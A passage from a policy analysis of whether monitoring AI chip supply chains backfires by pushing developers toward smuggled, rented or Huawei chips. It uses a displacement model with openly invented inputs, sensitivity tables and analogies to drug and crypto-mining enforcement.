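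The limit will also shift as chips improve. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), their computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 40,000 H100-equivalents in three years instead of 10,000. That is enough to reach California's threshold in about ten weeks.

### Which case fits which alternative

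Downloading a model is most like copying encryption software, because both cost almost nothing and nobody can recall the copies. But encryption software runs on any computer, whereas serving a capable model to millions of people takes a data centre. An overseer may also learn about a large training run before the developer publishes the model, a warning overseers didn't have before someone posted an encryption program.

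Smuggled chips, like diverted drug precursors, pass through middlemen who charge a markup, but a chip works for years. Drug makers use up each batch of chemicals and have to keep buying, so closing a supplier can cause an immediate shortage. A crackdown on chip smuggling would reduce new supply but leave the existing stock running.

When China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, miners moved their machines to Kazakhstan and the United States. Renting chips abroad most resembles this, but AI developers should react much faster when the rules change because they only need an account with another cloud company.

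The closest precedent for Huawei's chips may be Mexican methamphetamine. In both cases, a foreign producer was already growing before the controls and then gained customers because of them. But Mexican methamphetamine was purer and cheaper than the American drug, while Huawei's chips are slower and cost more for the same computing power. Beijing also encourages buyers to choose Huawei, whereas no government encouraged Americans to buy Mexican methamphetamine. This backing makes displacement more likely than the drug case suggests, although Huawei's prices make it more expensive.

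Like Bitcoin mining, decentralised training pools machines from many owners and can pay contributors in cryptocurrency. But chips that train a model together have to exchange results regularly, while miners hardly need to communicate. Epoch AI compared decentralised training with Bitcoin and Folding@home and concluded that the largest decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, though probably not enough to catch the leading developers this decade.

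### A worked example with invented inputs

The AI developers in the following example fall into three groups. Every input is invented. As before, d is the share of harm from developers who move, q the share from those who stop, k the change in movers' harm and e the cut in stayers' harm. The measure changes a group's harm by

d·k − q − e(1 − d − q)

and a positive result means backfire. For state-backed developers, the sum is

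0.7 × 0.6 − 0.05 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.7 − 0.05) = +0.32

| Group | Share of total harm | d | q | e | k | Change within the group | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established firms | 60% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.319 | −0.191 |
| Small developers | 10% | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.12 | −0.012 |
| State-backed developers | 30% | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.32 | +0.096 |
| All | 100% | | | | | | −0.107 |

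Monitoring reduces total harm by about 11%, even though it makes state-backed developers 32% more harmful. Established firms account for nearly all of the benefit, because few of them leave the monitored supply chain and those that stay behave better.

If the overseer could exempt state-backed developers and keep monitoring everyone else, total harm would fall by about 20%. But the exemption would be hard to limit to those developers, and it would look like a reward for threatening to leave.

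The result depends on how the harm divides among the groups. If small developers stay at 10% and state-backed developers account for a share s, established firms account for 0.9 − s. The total is zero when

−0.319 × (0.9 − s) − 0.012 + 0.32 × s = 0

which gives an s of about 0.47. So two people could agree about how every group would respond to monitoring and still disagree about whether it backfires, because one thinks state-backed developers account for 30% of the danger and the other thinks 50%.

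### Changing k

A k of 0.6 is a strong assumption for developers whose alternative is weak. If a developer's budget is fixed and harm is proportional to computing power, then

1 + k = r / p

where p is how many times more the alternative costs per operation and r is how many times more dangerous each operation becomes. If the alternative costs twice as much, a k of 0.6 means that each operation has become 3.2 times as dangerous.

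If small and state-backed developers who move instead become only 20% more dangerous per operation and pay twice as much for computing power, k is 1.2 / 2 − 1, or −0.4. The change is −0.30 for small developers and −0.38 for state-backed ones, and the total falls to −0.335. Monitoring then does about three times as much good as before, mostly because it pushes developers to more expensive suppliers, from whom they buy less computing power.

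Overseers shouldn't rely on that. A company might stay rather than accept such a bad bargain, which would make d smaller. A government can also pay the difference. If Beijing doubled its developers' budgets, k would be 0.2 and monitoring would backfire slightly for that group, at +0.04.

The alternative may also improve. In the next table, k for state-backed developers starts at −0.4 and rises by 0.2 a year as a rival chip industry matures. The other inputs are the same as in the first example.

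| Year | k, state-backed developers | Change within that group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.38 | −0.317 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.233 |
| 6 | 0.6 | +0.32 | −0.107 |
| 9 | 1.2 | +0.74 | +0.019 |

The measure starts to backfire for state-backed developers in the fourth year, but not overall until the ninth. The total turns positive only if k exceeds 1.11. Even if the rival's chips cost no more than monitored ones, developers who switched to them would have to become more than twice as dangerous per operation for the measure to backfire.

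The rate of 0.2 a year is a guess, and the evidence on how fast Huawei is improving is mixed. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from almost threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two leads would put Nvidia about 200-fold ahead in computing power in 2026 and 100-fold ahead in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. Huawei does better in 2026 if all its chips are counted, with almost 4% of Nvidia's computing power, partly because half of them use slower memory instead of high-bandwidth memory.

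But a developer doesn't need to match Nvidia's total output to train a dangerous model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Huawei's Inner Mongolian site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, up from 81,000 now. At the efficiency assumed earlier, the larger site would reach California's threshold in three weeks instead of five.

### Which input matters most

The next table compares the inputs by changing one at a time and keeping the rest as in the first example. The ranges are also guesses.

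| Input | Favourable value | Total | Unfavourable value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k, state-backed developers | −0.4 | −0.317 | 1.2 | +0.019 |
| Share of harm, state-backed developers | 10% | −0.235 | 60% | +0.084 |
| e, established firms | 0.5 | −0.219 | 0 | +0.060 |
| d, state-backed developers | 0.1 | −0.251 | 0.9 | −0.059 |
| d, established firms | 0 | −0.117 | 0.1 | −0.069 |
| k, small developers | −0.4 | −0.125 | 1 | −0.083 |

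Total harm depends most on k for state-backed developers, followed closely by their share of the harm, though slightly different ranges would reverse that order. The number of developers who leave has less effect, although most of the public argument is about it. Even if 90% of state-backed developers moved, monitoring would still reduce total harm.

The value of e for established firms deserves much more attention than it gets. If monitoring made those firms only 10% less harmful instead of 30%, the total would be slightly above zero. If it improved nobody's behaviour, the total would be +0.088. A register that nobody acts on could therefore backfire even if it drove away no more developers than a useful one. But developers would have less reason to avoid such a register, so d and e would probably fall together.

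### Evidence and guesses

Prices are the best-documented input. Analysts have published markups for smuggled chips, price quotes for Huawei's chips and estimates of the extra cost of training across many sites. These help to estimate p, but not r, the danger of each operation.

Tests of Chinese hardware would further narrow the estimate of p. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, could plausibly have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, as it claims. If outsiders could confirm how much time and electricity the training run took, they could estimate the real penalty for training on Chinese chips. Chip prices alone leave out failed runs and the cost of rewriting software.

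There is some evidence for d, but only from other fields or from measures that mixed monitoring with restriction. Comparing Nvidia's foreign and American orders before and after its location requirement would provide better evidence.

Nobody has measured r. DeepSeek may offer a chance to do so, since two analysts expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028. Researchers could compare the safety tests it publishes, the access it gives outside testers and the security of its models before and after the switch. One company is a small sample, and its behaviour might change for other reasons, so researchers would also need to follow Chinese developers who kept using Nvidia chips.

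To estimate e, testers could compare models trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations with models trained with slightly less. If the California law makes developers more careful, models just above the threshold should do better on independent safety tests. Too few developers may train models near the threshold for this to work, and some might stay just below it to avoid the law.

The shares of harm are judgements about events that mostly haven't happened, such as a developer losing control of a model or helping someone build a weapon. Surveys of experts could show how much these judgements differ, but wouldn't verify them.

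Monitoring itself would provide some of the missing data. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without customer checks, the US government can't know how China uses the computing power it gets. A government that waits for good estimates before monitoring may wait indefinitely. A small trial with a comparison group would produce some of the data and limit the damage if monitoring backfired.

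### Errors that distort the estimate

Counting only detected evasion can understate how much is happening. In October, Fortune (2021) reported that Beijing's efforts against Bitcoin mining were "paying off" because China's observed share had effectively hit zero, but added that covert mining was probably continuing. By January 2022 the measured share was back to 21%.

Better detection can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose evaders obtain 1,000 chips a year and investigators find a quarter of them. A new register cuts the number obtained to 800 but lets investigators find half. The recorded total rises from 250 to 400, so the register appears to have encouraged evasion.

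Detected smuggling cases also come in clusters and can become public late. Epoch AI notes that catching one repeat offender can reveal many earlier shipments, and that the public indictment in the Supermicro case came long after officials halted shipments. A jump in known smuggling may therefore reflect smuggling from a year or two earlier.

Estimating how many chips nobody can account for depends less on police work. Koopmanschap and Barten note that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave around a million. Many of those probably belong to small companies that nobody has looked into, so the figure is an upper limit on hidden chips, not an estimate of evasion.

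**Treating a ban as monitoring.** The d of 0.7 for state-backed developers is invented, but real figures that seem to support it are easy to find. Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). By the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share was 34% and Huawei's was 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia had lost almost two thirds of its former share.

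But those buyers were responding to much more than monitoring. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) attributes the fall in Nvidia's share to American restrictions on powerful chips, Beijing's promotion of domestic ones, and the approvals Chinese companies need for imports. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia still leads where computing demands are greatest. Market share is therefore a poor measure of how many of the most capable developers have moved.

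**Ignoring what would have happened anyway.** Suppose 70% of state-backed developers, measured by harm, do move, but 60% would have moved without monitoring because of the ban or orders from their government. Monitoring makes no difference to that 60%. It causes only the other 10% to move, while 5% stop and 25% stay as before. The change for the group is

0.1 × 0.6 − 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.25 = −0.04

So monitoring no longer backfires even for state-backed developers, and it reduces total harm by about 22% instead of 11%. With these inputs, monitoring backfires for the group only if it causes at least about a quarter of the moves.

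Criminologists guard against a similar mistake. *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* introduced a measure that compares the change in crime around a crime-prevention project with the change inside it, because a project can't have pushed crime elsewhere if crime didn't fall where the project took place. By the same reasoning, if monitored buyers order as many Nvidia chips as comparable unmonitored ones, a rise in Huawei's sales is not evidence that monitoring drove buyers away from Nvidia.

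A study that ends too early can mistake a temporary effect for a lasting one. After the American wholesale law of 1989, the purity of methamphetamine fell by about 17 percentage points. Giommoni and colleagues report that it began to recover after three years and passed 80% of its earlier level within five. Someone who studied only the first two years would have missed the recovery.

For AI, the groups themselves may change over time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how the falling cost of an AI capability gives more actors a reason to acquire it. If small developers' share of the harm rose from 10% to 40% and established firms' share fell by the same amount, the total in the first example would change from −0.107 to −0.048. Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps improving, overseers could lose the ability to detect large training runs by physical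 means within a decade.

A late reading can mislead too. In the example with rising k, the measure does slight harm in the ninth year, but by then it has prevented far more. The accumulated harm doesn't exceed the accumulated benefit until year 17 if the danger from AI is the same every year, or year 10 if the danger doubles every year, because later years then count for much more.
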